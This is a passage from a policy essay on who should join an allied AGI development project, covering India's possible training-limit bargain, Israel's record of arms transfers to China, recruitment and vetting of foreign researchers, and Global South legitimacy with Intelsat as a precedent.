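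India accepts strict arms control when the rules are the same for everyone. It signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, declared a stockpile and finished destroying it in 2009. It has also accepted voluntary limits, such as on nuclear tests. It would therefore be more likely to accept a training limit if the limit applied equally to American companies and an independent body approved the runs than if Washington could change the limit with its own majority.

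The level of the limit would also matter. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 operations as a threshold for regulation, which the government-backed processors could reach in about eight days. India might readily sign a treaty with a limit of 10^27 but reject the same treaty with a limit of 10^25, even though the lower limit would do far more to control the models of 2026.

The 2008 nuclear agreement suggests a bargain in which India would open its largest data centres to inspection, seek approval for runs above the limit, and keep its own AI programme below it. In return, India would receive its share of the reserved equity, roughly 0.9 percent, and a long-term contract for access to finished models. In the nuclear agreement, the United States promised to help India build up a fuel reserve and find other suppliers if deliveries stopped. The AI contract could likewise list the only grounds for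 cutting off access and require several months' notice, except in an emergency. The project would run the models itself, and India would get no weights or algorithmic secrets. India could buy ordinary shares if it also wanted a vote.

The project does not need this bargain immediately, because India buys its AI processors from American companies and Washington could restrict those sales again. But it should make the offer before the large data centres open. Once they open, India would have more to give up, because a 0.3-gigawatt site with Nvidia's GB300 processors could complete a run of 10^27 operations in about three months.

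## Israel: AI talent and past defence technology transfers to China

Israel, like India, would mainly contribute engineers to an allied project. It has far fewer than India, but many already work on AI or AI chips, often for American companies. Israel also sold weapons to China for two decades, until the United States forced it to stop. Those sales are a reason for caution, but they are also a test case for the idea that a project can keep an untrustworthy partner if the senior partner can inspect and penalize it.

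### Engineers who already work for American companies

In 2025, 2.1 percent of Israeli LinkedIn members counted as AI talent, the highest rate among the countries compared in Ynetnews' *Israel has the world's densest AI talent pool*. But Switzerland and Singapore have the most leading AI authors and inventors relative to population, with about 110 each per 100,000 people, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*.

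The total number of good researchers available to an allied project would matter more than the number per head, and Israel has only about 10 million people. It ranks fifth in the number of AI companies, behind the United States, China, Canada and Britain. Investors put about $19 billion into its AI companies between 2013 and 2025, roughly what Amazon plans to spend in one month of 2026. Israeli researchers have contributed to about 4 percent of the world's significant machine-learning systems, according to Ynetnews' *New report on AI in Israel highlights strengths, challenges*. That share is large for a small country, but the project could manage without Israel's contribution.

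Multinational companies employ about a third of Israel's high-tech workers, according to Calcalist, and have more than 400 research centres there, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *AI Strategy 2026* (2026). Nvidia has over 5,000 employees in Israel (Calcalist's *Nvidia's Israeli expansion accelerates with hundreds of new hires*), many of whom came from Mellanox, an Israeli company whose networking equipment links AI processors. Nvidia plans a campus for 10,000 people, with construction due to start in 2027, according to i24NEWS's *Nvidia announces new Israeli campus, plans for 10,000 employees*. Intel lists 9,335 employees in Israel, including factory workers. Amazon's Annapurna Labs, which began as an Israeli start-up, designs the Trainium chips that Anthropic uses. Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has an office in Tel Aviv.

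The United States therefore already gets much of what Israel could contribute without a treaty. Israel is a poor place for the project's data centres because it scores badly on energy and physical infrastructure, and its enemies' missiles can reach the whole country.

### The Lavi and the J-10

The Lavi was an Israeli fighter aircraft that the United States supported with more than $2 billion in aid. American companies supplied about 40 percent of its components, according to The National Interest's *China's J-10 'Vigorous Dragon'* (2019). Israel cancelled the Lavi in 1987. A year later, China began work on the J-10, which looks similar, with a single engine, an air intake under the body and small extra wings near the nose.

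Israel sold China some aviation technology. A senior Israeli official admitted this but called the contracts "very small in magnitude", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Washington Investigates Reports Israel Helped China Develop Jet* (1995). The dispute is over whether the sales included American technology. The US Office of Naval Intelligence concluded in the 1990s that they did, as Lopez reported in Flight International. A House committee made similar allegations about guidance systems and avionics (aircraft electronics). In 2008 the defence publisher Jane's quoted Russian engineers who said the manufacturer of China's J-10 fighter had a prototype of Israel's Lavi fighter. The National Interest points out that the Russians might have been spreading misinformation, and that the J-10 is heavier than the Lavi and has a Russian engine.

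Israel and China both deny the transfer. The State Department investigated and said in January 1995 that it had found no evidence of anything illegal. According to JTA's *U.S. Launches an Investigation into Alleged Israeli Sales to China*, Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, gave the US defence secretary a personal assurance, and an earlier investigation had cleared Israel of selling Patriot missiles to China. The affair led to no known sanctions and no reform of Israel's export controls.

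### The Phalcon radar

In 1996 Israel agreed to sell China the Phalcon, an Israeli-developed radar system that would be mounted on a Russian aircraft to track planes and ships at long range. In November 1999 the State Department said it had no reason to think the radar contained US-controlled technology, so American law could not stop the sale (Arms Control Association's *Mixed U.S. Signals on Israel-China Deal* (1999)).

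Washington objected because the radar would help China in a war over Taiwan and could increase American casualties. According to Evron's *Between Beijing and Washington* (2013), Israel gave way because the United States hinted that it might cut military aid and because Israel wanted American support in talks with the Palestinians. Israel cancelled the sale in July 2000, three months after its prime minister had led China's president to expect delivery. It later paid China hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation, according to DefenceTalk.

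Israel agreed to consult the Pentagon and the State Department about arms exports to China but left its licensing system largely unchanged.

### The Harpy drones

The Harpy is an Israeli drone that detects a radar's signal and crashes into the radar. By 1999 Israel had sold China about 100 of them for $55 million to $70 million, according to Jamestown Foundation's *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China*. The drone contained no American technology. The US government knew about the sale and disliked it, but did not explicitly object.

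The dispute began in 2004, when the United States learned of further work on the Harpy drones, some of which China had sent back to Israel. Israel called the work maintenance, but American officials suspected an upgrade that would let the drones find radars even when they were switched off (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales*). Publicly available evidence does not establish which account is correct.

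This time the United States immediately suspended cooperation on the F-35 and other projects, demanded details of more than 60 Israeli deals with China, and wanted the director-general of Israel's defence ministry removed. In August 2005 the two governments signed a classified memorandum. Israel dropped the Harpy work, agreed to compensate China and promised new laws. The United States restored cooperation in stages as Israel carried out its promises.

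Evron writes that the memorandum required Israel to get American approval for any export to China of defence or dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). But a Pentagon spokesman said it "doesn't create any veto power for the United States", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Reach China Arms Deal*. Both accounts could be nearly right if Israel has no formal duty to obey American objections but never exports over them.

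### The law of 2007

Before the reforms, a single unit of Israel's defence ministry both promoted arms exports and licensed them. The ministry opened a separate export-control division in 2006. *Defense Export Control in 2007* (Eilam, 2007) attributes this change to the rift with Washington. The Defense Export Control Law of 2007 added foreign relations to the reasons for controlling exports, and the foreign ministry gained a role in licensing.

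The reforms seem to have ended official arms sales to China. A speaker in the Atlantic Council's *China Israel Relations Transcript* (2022) says there have been basically none since the law. Evron found that the defence ministry had become stricter than the US government. The ministry stopped Israeli companies from selling security equipment for the 2008 Beijing Olympics, while Western companies sold theirs.

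But technology continued to reach China through civilian business. Evron describes Israeli companies that revealed their source code to Chinese customers to win sales. Huawei ran a development centre in Israel through a local company, Toga Networks, and tried to recruit engineers from American competitors there. This kind of transfer should be a greater concern for an AI project than drones. Israel's economy ministry, not the defence export agency, generally licenses dual-use exports to civilian customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Israel Export Control Information*.

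### Chinese investment and the port of Haifa

American pressure was less effective against Chinese investment. In 2015 Shanghai International Port Group, the only bidder, won the contract to run a new port at Haifa. Washington worried because Israel bases its submarines there and the US Sixth Fleet visits (Middle East Institute's *Israel-China-US Triangle and Haifa Port Project*). Israel kept the contract, and the port opened in September 2021.

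*Three Years of the Bay Port*, from the Israeli think tank INSS, argues that events have disproved most of the fears about the port. An American warship visited Haifa a month after the opening, others followed, and Israel's security authorities reported no problems. The visits suggest that the US Navy considered the risk tolerable, but the lack of reported problems does not rule out espionage, because successful spying would go undetected.

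In 2019 Israel created a committee to advise regulators on the security risks of foreign investment, but its original remit left out most high-tech companies. Israel has since excluded Chinese companies from some projects and accepted them in others. In 2024 it barred China Harbour Engineering, for security reasons, from building an oil-products berth in Haifa Bay, but the same company will now build an Israeli power station, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026).

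### Missiles sold in secret

The most serious known case since 2020 involves private sellers. In February 2021 Israel's domestic security service announced an investigation of more than 20 Israelis, including former defence-industry employees, suspected of making armed cruise missiles and selling them to an Asian country (Shin Bet's *Joint ISA-Israel Police Investigation* (2021)). That December prosecutors named the country as China and notified ten people and three companies of plans to charge them, alleging that the group had exported dozens of missiles. The Times of Israel's *10 Israelis set to be indicted for illegally exporting missiles to China* adds that the alleged broker, Ephraim Menashe, had faced a similar investigation in 2006.

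Israel still enforces its defence export law. In June 2026, prosecutors charged a technology company and two of its officials under a plea agreement over unlicensed defence exports (The Jerusalem Post, *Israeli tech firm indicted over defense export violations*). The prosecutors have not said where the exports went.

If the missile allegations are true, Israel caught the sellers only after the missiles had left. With stolen weights, that would be too late.

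### Whether costs and inspection are enough

The Phalcon and Harpy disputes support the idea that a senior partner can change an ally's behaviour without expelling it. Israel gave up profitable sales, rewrote its law and damaged its relations with China. It ordered F-35s in 2010, five years after its suspension, whereas Turkey lost its place in the programme. The first dispute cost Israel one sale and did not lead to reform. Israel changed its rules only after the second, when Washington froze joint projects and made resuming them conditional on specific changes.

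However, Washington could observe the Phalcon and Harpy deals. The aircraft for the Phalcon sat in Israel for months before the cancellation, and China flew Harpy drones in a military exercise. Both were Israel's own products, so neither sale leaked an American secret. In the Lavi case, where American secrets may have leaked, investigators could not establish what had happened. Someone who copies algorithmic secrets would leave even less evidence than someone who passed on aircraft designs.

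Inspection has also failed in Israel. In the 1960s American inspectors repeatedly visited the nuclear reactor at Dimona, but Israel hid an underground plutonium extraction plant from them. A copied AI model would be much easier to hide than that plant was.

The threat to withhold aid may weaken too. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in January 2026 that he wanted to phase out American military aid within ten years. Congress has also been reluctant to withhold weapons, which makes the threat less credible. In 2025 the Senate refused to advance two resolutions against arms sales to Israel, by votes of 15 to 83 and 15 to 82 (Sharp, 2025, *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel*).

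Israel now has less reason to help China. *China Is Burning All Its Bridges with Israel* (Grossman, 2024) describes how Beijing has supported Palestinian statehood and moved closer to Iran. In an INSS survey, 57 percent of Israelis considered China unfriendly or hostile. The Israeli government therefore seems unlikely to transfer technology to China deliberately today, but greedy individuals and Chinese recruiters remain a risk.

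### Israeli espionage against the United States

Israel has also spied on the United States. Jonathan Pollard, an American naval intelligence analyst, gave Israel large quantities of classified documents before his arrest in 1985. Israel at first called this a rogue operation and admitted responsibility only in 1998. When Pollard moved to Israel in 2020, Netanyahu met him at the airport. In a document leaked by Edward Snowden, an American intelligence official cites an assessment that ranked Israel's intelligence service the third most aggressive against the United States.

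Defenders of Israel reply that allies, including the United States, spy on one another. The Snowden documents show that American intelligence shared unfiltered intercepts with Israel, so the officials who knew about the spying thought cooperation was worth the risk. A copy of the weights in Israel would also be less dangerous than one in China.

These are good reasons to keep cooperating, but not to share the weights. Intelligence agencies can choose which intercepts to share, whereas anyone with a complete model has all of its abilities. Israel might also fail to protect what it took. Excluding Israel would give its officials fewer legitimate reasons to be near the secrets, though it would not stop Israel from spying.

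### The war in Gaza

Israel's membership would also affect how other countries saw the project. The war that followed the Hamas-led attack of October 2023 killed more than 70,000 people in Gaza, according to its health ministry. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Netanyahu's arrest. Israel rejects the charges and the court's authority. All the founding countries MacAskill proposes except the United States belong to the court. Four of them, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, imposed sanctions on two Israeli ministers in June 2025, and together they could block a major decision by the project.

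One reply is that the United States supplied most of Israel's imported weapons, so leaving Israel out would not separate the project from the war. Another is that a treaty might last until 2045, long after the ministers responsible have left office. Both have some merit as reasons not to exclude Israel permanently, but neither gives the founders a reason to accept the dispute now.

The war also shows why the project should sell Israel access to its models but keep the weights, so that it can withdraw access later. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that Israel was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

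### Research centres without membership

Suppose Israelis did 4 percent of the project's research, matching their share of significant machine-learning systems, and then all stopped. In Ryan Greenblatt's model of research progress, three years of work would take about three and a half weeks longer. Suppose instead Israel had full access and a 5 percent yearly chance of a serious leak. Adding Israel to nine members with a 2 percent chance each would raise the combined yearly risk by about 4 percentage points. If a leak erased a twelve-month lead, the added risk would reduce the expected lead by about six weeks over the same three years.

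The 5 percent rate is a guess, and a rate of 2 percent would bring the expected loss below three weeks. But the comparison overstates the benefit of membership, because most of these engineers would keep working for American companies even if Israel never joined.

Israel therefore fails the test for founding membership and for access to weights or algorithmic secrets, even though it is a democracy and signed both Pax Silica texts on their first day. It could buy finished models, and it could later buy ordinary shares if it wanted a vote. The project's contractors could keep their Israeli offices for work on chips and networking, but should hold the training secrets outside Israel.

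If Israel buys shares, the treaty should restrict what members sell to China, even when the technology is entirely their own. Ordinary secrecy rules would not have covered the Phalcon or the Harpy.

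## Recruiting foreign researchers or admitting their states

An allied project can hire a foreign researcher without giving anything to the researcher's government. After the Second World War, the United States brought in about 1,600 German scientists and engineers, including the rocket designer Wernher von Braun, and Germany had no say in what Washington did with their work. American AI companies also recruit abroad, and they already employ many of the Indian and Israeli engineers who might seem a reason to admit their countries.

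When the project recruits a foreign researcher, it gets a particular person whom it can vet and dismiss. If it admits the researcher's state instead, that state's government gets votes that could last until 2045, but none of its citizens has to join the project.

### Where leading researchers come from

The Global AI Talent Tracker samples authors whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It uses the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to origin. In the 2019 sample of 675 people, 59 percent worked at US institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, give the origins of that group, except for the last row, which is the remainder:

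| Country of first degree | Share of sampled researchers at US institutions, 2019 |
|---|---|
| United States | 31% |
| China | 27% |
| European countries | 11% |
| India | 11% |
| Everywhere else | 20% |

The next edition, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, used the 2022 conference. By then, people of American and Chinese origin made up 75 percent of the top researchers at US institutions, and all other countries supplied the remaining quarter. CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, an older study of senior, highly cited researchers, also found that China was the most common origin of those who came from abroad.

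Neither MacAskill nor Belfield includes China among the project's founding members. Even if the project admitted every American ally, it would still have to recruit researchers from China individually or do without them.

Most Chinese-origin researchers who came to the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang found that of the 100 in the 2019 sample who worked at US institutions, 87 still did in 2025, ten worked for Chinese institutions and three had gone elsewhere. The few who returned include Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. Yang is a counterexample to the claim in Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* that people who never left China are building its frontier AI, although a growing share of the people building it do seem never to have left.

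The fall in new arrivals is a bigger problem. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. More of them still enter the country than leave it (Fortune, 2026). India had the largest net outflow of AI talent in Stanford's 2025 data, according to ThePrint, so many researchers are apparently still willing to move abroad.

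### Visas

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreign professionals temporarily, and technology companies use it heavily. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on certain new petitions, mainly those for people outside the country. Foreign students who switched to an H-1B without leaving the United States did not have to pay, according to the Harvard International Office's *Additional updates on the presidential proclamation affecting H-1B visas* (2025).

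The payment has been litigated ever since. A judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025 (National Law Review). In June 2026 another judge ruled for 20 states that had challenged it (CBS News, 2026, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*), and in July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Trump nonetheless extended the measure to September 2027. By the time of the extension, more than 700 petitions had included the payment (Jacob, 2026, *Trump extends USD 100,000 H-1B visa payment requirement for another year*).

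The Department of Homeland Security wants to charge employers a separate fee of $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit on new H-1B visas (*Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*, 2026). According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, companies would have to pay it even for foreign graduates of American universities.

An AGI project could easily afford either visa fee. The proposed fee would cost $103 million for 1,000 researchers, about what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a day. Uncertainty is a bigger problem than the fees, because a researcher choosing between San Francisco and London cannot know what the visa rules will be next year, and employers usually apply for more H-1B visas than the legal cap allows.

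A treaty could make it easier to bring in foreign researchers. Employees of international organisations designated by the US president can enter on a G-4 visa, which has no annual limit. But MacAskill would have a company develop the AI under contract, and the company's employees would not qualify. The treaty should therefore either let the organisation employ the researchers itself or require the US to create a visa for the contractor's staff.

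### Clearances and export rules

A visa does not entitle anyone to see the project's algorithmic secrets. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States, as a "deemed export" to that person's country. For technology with both civilian and military uses, the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence determines which country that is, and permanent residents of the United States are exempt. If the project's secrets came under this rule, a Chinese researcher with a green card could see them without a licence, but one who had just arrived on an H-1B might need one.

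If the government classified the secrets, the green card would not be enough. Generally only American citizens can get a full US security clearance. A foreigner with rare skills can sometimes get limited access, but not to top-secret material. Permanent residents normally wait five years to apply for citizenship, so someone who received a green card in January 2027 could not expect a clearance before 2032.

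Strict rules would remove many of the people who now do the work. All 11 researchers Meta named as joining its new superintelligence lab in June 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China, the New York Times reported. The table below gives rough estimates for a whole project, based on Ryan Greenblatt's model of research progress. The estimates assume that the staff resemble the 2019 sample and that people are nationals of the country where they earned their first degree.

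| Whom the project would employ | Staff lost | Slower progress | Extra time for three years' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone not educated in China | 27% | 16% | 7 months |
| Anyone not educated in China or India | 38% | 23% | 11 months |
| Only people educated in the United States | 69% | 47% | 33 months |

The last row overstates the effect of a citizens-only rule, because many immigrants have become citizens. The sample also includes many professors, who may differ from AI company staff. Still, the first row is a strong argument against excluding people by origin. If a serious leak would erase a twelve-month lead, a ban that caused a seven-month delay would have to lower the chance of such a leak over those three years by nearly 60 percentage points to make up for the delay.

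Recruiting foreign researchers does carry a risk of espionage, though. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Starting in 2022, he had copied the information into a notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Google did not find out until late 2023.

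Treating everyone from China as a suspect would also do harm. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. The worst precedent is the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The US government withdrew his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led its missile development.

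The project would do better to vet people individually and limit what each of them can see. An engineer who improves the cooling of a data centre does not need to know how the model is trained. The few hundred people who do need to know could face the checks that Belfield describes, whatever their nationality.

### The British mission and Klaus Fuchs

The Quebec Agreement, which brought British scientists into the Manhattan Project, is the closest precedent for getting researchers by admitting their state. About two dozen of them worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Rudolf Peierls took charge of calculations on implosion, which set off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core, after the physicist Edward Teller declined to do them. James Tuck helped develop the explosive charges that squeezed the core evenly.

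Opinions differ on how much the British scientists mattered to the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, called the British contribution "helpful but not vital". Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, thought the British mission was essential to his division's work. Bethe's view probably deserves more weight on the physics, since he worked with these scientists every day, while Groves was thinking of the whole project, which employed more than 100,000 people.

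Several members of the British mission were refugees whom Britain had recruited individually. Peierls was born in Germany and Otto Frisch in Austria. In 1940 British security rules kept them out of secret radar research, so they worked on uranium and wrote the memorandum that first showed an atomic bomb was practical. Frisch became a British citizen within days so that he could go to Los Alamos.

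Klaus Fuchs had a similar background. He joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain the next year. In 1934 the German consulate in Bristol told the local police that he was a communist. Britain's security service, MI5, knew of this accusation when Peierls wanted to hire him for atomic research in 1941, but it gave little weight to the Nazi government's word and found nothing else definite against him. Fuchs began passing secrets to Soviet intelligence that year. Britain made him a citizen in 1942 and sent him to the United States at the end of 1943. Groves accepted Britain's assurance that its scientists had clearance, and he did not have Fuchs investigated again.

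From New York, Fuchs gave the Soviet Union information about uranium enrichment. From Los Alamos, he gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, including its materials and dimensions. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy, and historians often estimate that he saved the Soviet program a year or two. He confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers had found evidence of a spy in old Soviet messages.

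The Fuchs case counts against recruitment because Britain hired him, a foreigner, for his ability after a poor check of his past. It also counts against admission because the United States accepted him on the word of Britain, a member government. Britain badly needed physicists, so it had a reason to give Fuchs the benefit of the doubt. Any member of an AI project that wanted its own people in important jobs would have a reason to do the same for them.

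Employing only native-born Americans would not have kept the secret either. Theodore Hall, a physicist born in New York, separately told the Soviet Union about implosion. A ban on German refugees would have kept out Fuchs, but also Peierls and Bethe. An allied project should accept each member government's records on its own citizens, but have a team drawn from several members decide who gets access.

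### When governments can keep researchers at home

The case for admitting states is that they may be able to withhold their researchers. The threats MacAskill lists in the plan Forethought published include a country banning its citizens from working on AI projects in the United States.

China already restricts travel by some of its AI researchers. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's owner was holding their passports. These measures work on researchers still in China but do little about those already settled abroad, although Beijing could pressure their relatives.

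Democracies can also restrict their citizens' work abroad. In October 2022 the United States forbade Americans to help make advanced chips in China without a licence, and some left their jobs at Chinese companies within days. An ally could pass a similar law about AGI, but it would be hard to enforce against people who already live in California, and some of them would probably renounce their old citizenship to keep their jobs.

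Britain could withhold more than most allies because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The British government could try to use its export and investment laws to stop DeepMind from handing its research to an American project. Talent is therefore a good reason to admit Britain, though both plans already include it for other reasons. Most other allies have only individual researchers to withhold. The project could offer their governments fast visas and early access to models in return for a promise not to stop their citizens from joining, and would not need to give them a vote.

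MacAskill also expects some researchers to refuse to join even without a ban. Foreigners may be nervous about building AGI that would leave the United States wholly dominant, and Americans may be reluctant to work for any government project. He thinks an international project would attract more people from both groups and make them more willing to accept tight security.

There is some evidence that AI staff will refuse work they dislike. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google did not renew it. But they objected to what the AI was for, and adding Canada or Germany to the contract would hardly have changed their minds. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British mission, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, though nearly all his colleagues stayed. He left even though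 Britain was a partner in the Manhattan Project.

In Greenblatt's model, three years of work would take about six weeks longer if a tenth of the foreign-educated staff refused to join. More than half of the foreign-educated researchers in the 2019 sample came from China and India, and they would have little reason to feel reassured if Japan or the Netherlands had a vote.

### How long human researchers will stay scarce

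AI is starting to do more of the research itself. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the independent evaluator METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Tadepalli attributes much of the speed-up to growing research compute.

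At first, AI help with research probably makes good researchers more valuable, because someone who picks the right experiments can have AI agents run many more of them. Later, AI may replace researchers. If AI did half of the research labour and could substitute for people, losing everyone educated in China would slow progress by 8 percent rather than 16. If AI did nine-tenths, the slowdown would be about 1.5 percent. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will be able to replace even the best human researchers in 2027.

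If that forecast is even roughly right, a state's researchers are a poor reason to give it a permanent vote, because the vote could outlast the need for them by more than fifteen years. If it is wrong and researchers stay scarce through the 2030s, the project can keep hiring them individually.

Automation would also make strict vetting easier, because fewer people would need to know the secrets. The project would still need trusted people to monitor the AIs doing the research, and each of them would know more and have more power than a typical lab employee does now. Clearing them can take most of a year, so the governments should start vetting candidates before they finish negotiating the treaty.

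## Global South states and the legitimacy of the project

The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, have about 9 percent of the world's people. Most of the rest live in the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Few of these countries have anything an allied project could not easily buy, so the argument for admitting them is mainly about legitimacy. MacAskill concedes that his list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control over AGI.

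### A say in decisions and a share of the results

People may accept an institution because they have a say in its decisions, as when voters accept an election they lost. Political scientists call this input legitimacy. They use the term output legitimacy when people accept an institution because it gives them good results, as when patients trust a hospital whose managers they never chose.

Belfield calls a project legitimate if people widely accept its process as fair and it distributes the benefits broadly. He thinks advanced AI may change societies so profoundly that it requires democratic consent, and he ranks an allied project above a purely American one because several accountable governments would form it. But those governments answer to their own voters, and a Kenyan cannot vote out a German chancellor who supported a dangerous deployment. Belfield's argument shows that adding allies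 makes a project more legitimate in the allied countries, but it does much less to show that Kenyans should accept the project.

### Testing the argument for a seat

The argument for including the Global South is that AGI will affect everyone, that those it affects should have a say, that a club of rich states gives most of them no say, and that people who are shut out will resist.

AGI will almost certainly affect everyone. Someone in Lagos who never used the project's models could still lose work because of them, and would not escape a global catastrophe.

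The principle that people should have a say in rules others enforce against them is more plausible than the broader claim that everyone affected should have a say. Taken literally, the broader claim would give Brazilians a vote at the Federal Reserve, because American interest rates affect them. The narrower principle applies to MacAskill's project. A country that trained a very large model without permission would lose its good standing and all AI-related trade with the project's members. Nigeria would therefore have to obey a limit it had no part in setting, even if it never joined.

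Poorer states can get some say in a project led by rich ones, because any government that accepts the rules can buy shares. But a seat on the board takes more than 1 percent of the investment, or over $10 billion if the project costs $1 trillion. Brazil and Indonesia could afford that, but Kenya could not, because it is about 7 percent of Kenya's annual GDP, compared with roughly half a percent of Brazil's.

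The prediction of resistance is the argument's weakest step, because resentment does not give a country much leverage. In 2017, 122 countries, most of them in the Global South, voted for a UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Excluded governments could still ban the project's products, host Chinese data centres or join China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. But the threat of such resistance is a reason to favour governments that can cause trouble, such as Brazil's, over those that can't, such as Malawi's, even though Malawi's people may need protection more.

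### Who would speak for the Global South

The G77, the main group of developing countries at the United Nations, has more than 130 members, and no two or three of them could speak for the rest. The long dispute over enlarging the UN Security Council shows how reluctant countries are to let a neighbour represent them. Pakistan opposes a permanent seat for India, Argentina and Mexico oppose one for Brazil, and African governments have never agreed on which African countries should get one.

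Autocratic governments raise a further problem, because their acceptance of the project is very weak evidence that their people accept it. An autocrat may bargain well for his country, since he also benefits when it gets richer. But he may keep the dividend, and he has little reason to object if the project sells surveillance tools. In Equatorial Guinea, oil has made the ruling family very rich, and a French court convicted the vice president, who is the president's son, of embezzlement in 2017. The project could reduce the problem by paying citizens directly or by funding vaccines and clinics.

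### What a tenth of the equity is worth

MacAskill reserves a tenth of the equity for countries in good standing, with half of that divided equally and half by population. If 185 states outside the founding group qualify, each gets 0.027 percent of the total equity from the equal division, plus its share by population. The table assumes the project pays out profits of $1 trillion a year, about six times the record $161 billion that Saudi Aramco earned in 2022.

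| State | Share of equity | Dividend per year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.0% | $10 billion | $7 |
| Indonesia | 0.22% | $2.2 billion | $8 |
| Nigeria | 0.19% | $1.9 billion | $8 |
| Brazil | 0.17% | $1.7 billion | $8 |
| Kenya | 0.07% | $0.7 billion | $11 |
| Tuvalu | 0.03% | $0.3 billion | Over $25,000 |

If the founders also received part of the reserve, India's share would fall to about 0.9 percent. Dividing the whole reserve by population would be fairer to individuals. It would nearly double India's share and raise Nigeria's to 0.32 percent, but very small states like Tuvalu would get less.

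A payment of $8 per person each year would not persuade many Nigerians that the project had a right to reshape their economy. The payments would matter if AGI raised the project's profits to $30 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of today's world economy. Nigeria would then receive about $56 billion a year, more than its federal government planned to spend in 2025.

The reserve probably carries no votes. India would not get a board seat either, because the 1 percent rule counts investment and the reserved shares are free. Even if the reserve did vote, its 10 votes out of 100 could not block a major decision alone, whereas any four founders could block one no matter how little equity they held.

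Countries in good standing would get other benefits that could be worth more than the dividend. Forethought lists cheap but restricted access to models, trade in products that AI develops, a promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, and "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", which the draft does not define. For a country with few doctors, cheap access to a very good medical model might matter most. However, the members decide who is in good standing, and the draft gives non-members no appeal, so Nigeria could lose all of these benefits without having a vote on the decision.

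Poor countries have also recently seen a similar promise fall short. COVAX, the programme that bought COVID-19 vaccines for them, planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It reached 1 billion only in January 2022, partly because rich countries had bought up the early supply and India had restricted exports.

### How Intelsat brought developing countries in

Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his plan, provides the best evidence of how developing countries respond to an organisation that rich states designed. It was meant partly to serve those countries, since the 1962 American law that led to it called for service to "economically less developed countries" as well as rich ones (COMSAT, 1978). The law also created COMSAT, a private company that represented the United States and managed the satellites for Intelsat's members.

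Even so, within a month of passing the law, the US government had decided to keep developing countries out of the negotiations. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the reasons. The government wanted votes weighted by use of the system, and it expected developing countries to demand one vote per country. It thought the Soviet Union might stall any talks at the United Nations. It also expected the real opposition to come from European governments protecting their colonial cable and radio networks, and thought developing countries would be easy to persuade later.

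They did join later, and the American share fell as they did:

| Date | Members | US share |
|---|---|---|
| August 1964 | 11 | 60.1% of votes |
| 1969 | Over 60 | At least 50.5%, guaranteed |
| From 1973 | Over 100 by 1977 | At most 40% |
| 1996 | Over 130 | 19% of the investment |

The last US figure comes from GAO, which notes that this was still the largest single share.

The 1964 agreement was explicitly temporary. The United States agreed to renegotiate it later in exchange for a quick deal on favourable terms, and the talks ran from February 1969 to May 1971. One subject was how to divide the investment among the members. *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) include a paper on how often to adjust members' shares and how to treat new members. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise that became the basis of the final text,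 which took effect on 12 February 1973.

Under the new terms, COMSAT lost its management role after a transition, and every country got one vote in an assembly that could amend the treaty. A board with weighted votes still ran daily business. The preamble of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) repeated a UN principle that satellite communication should be available to all nations "on a global and nondiscriminatory basis".

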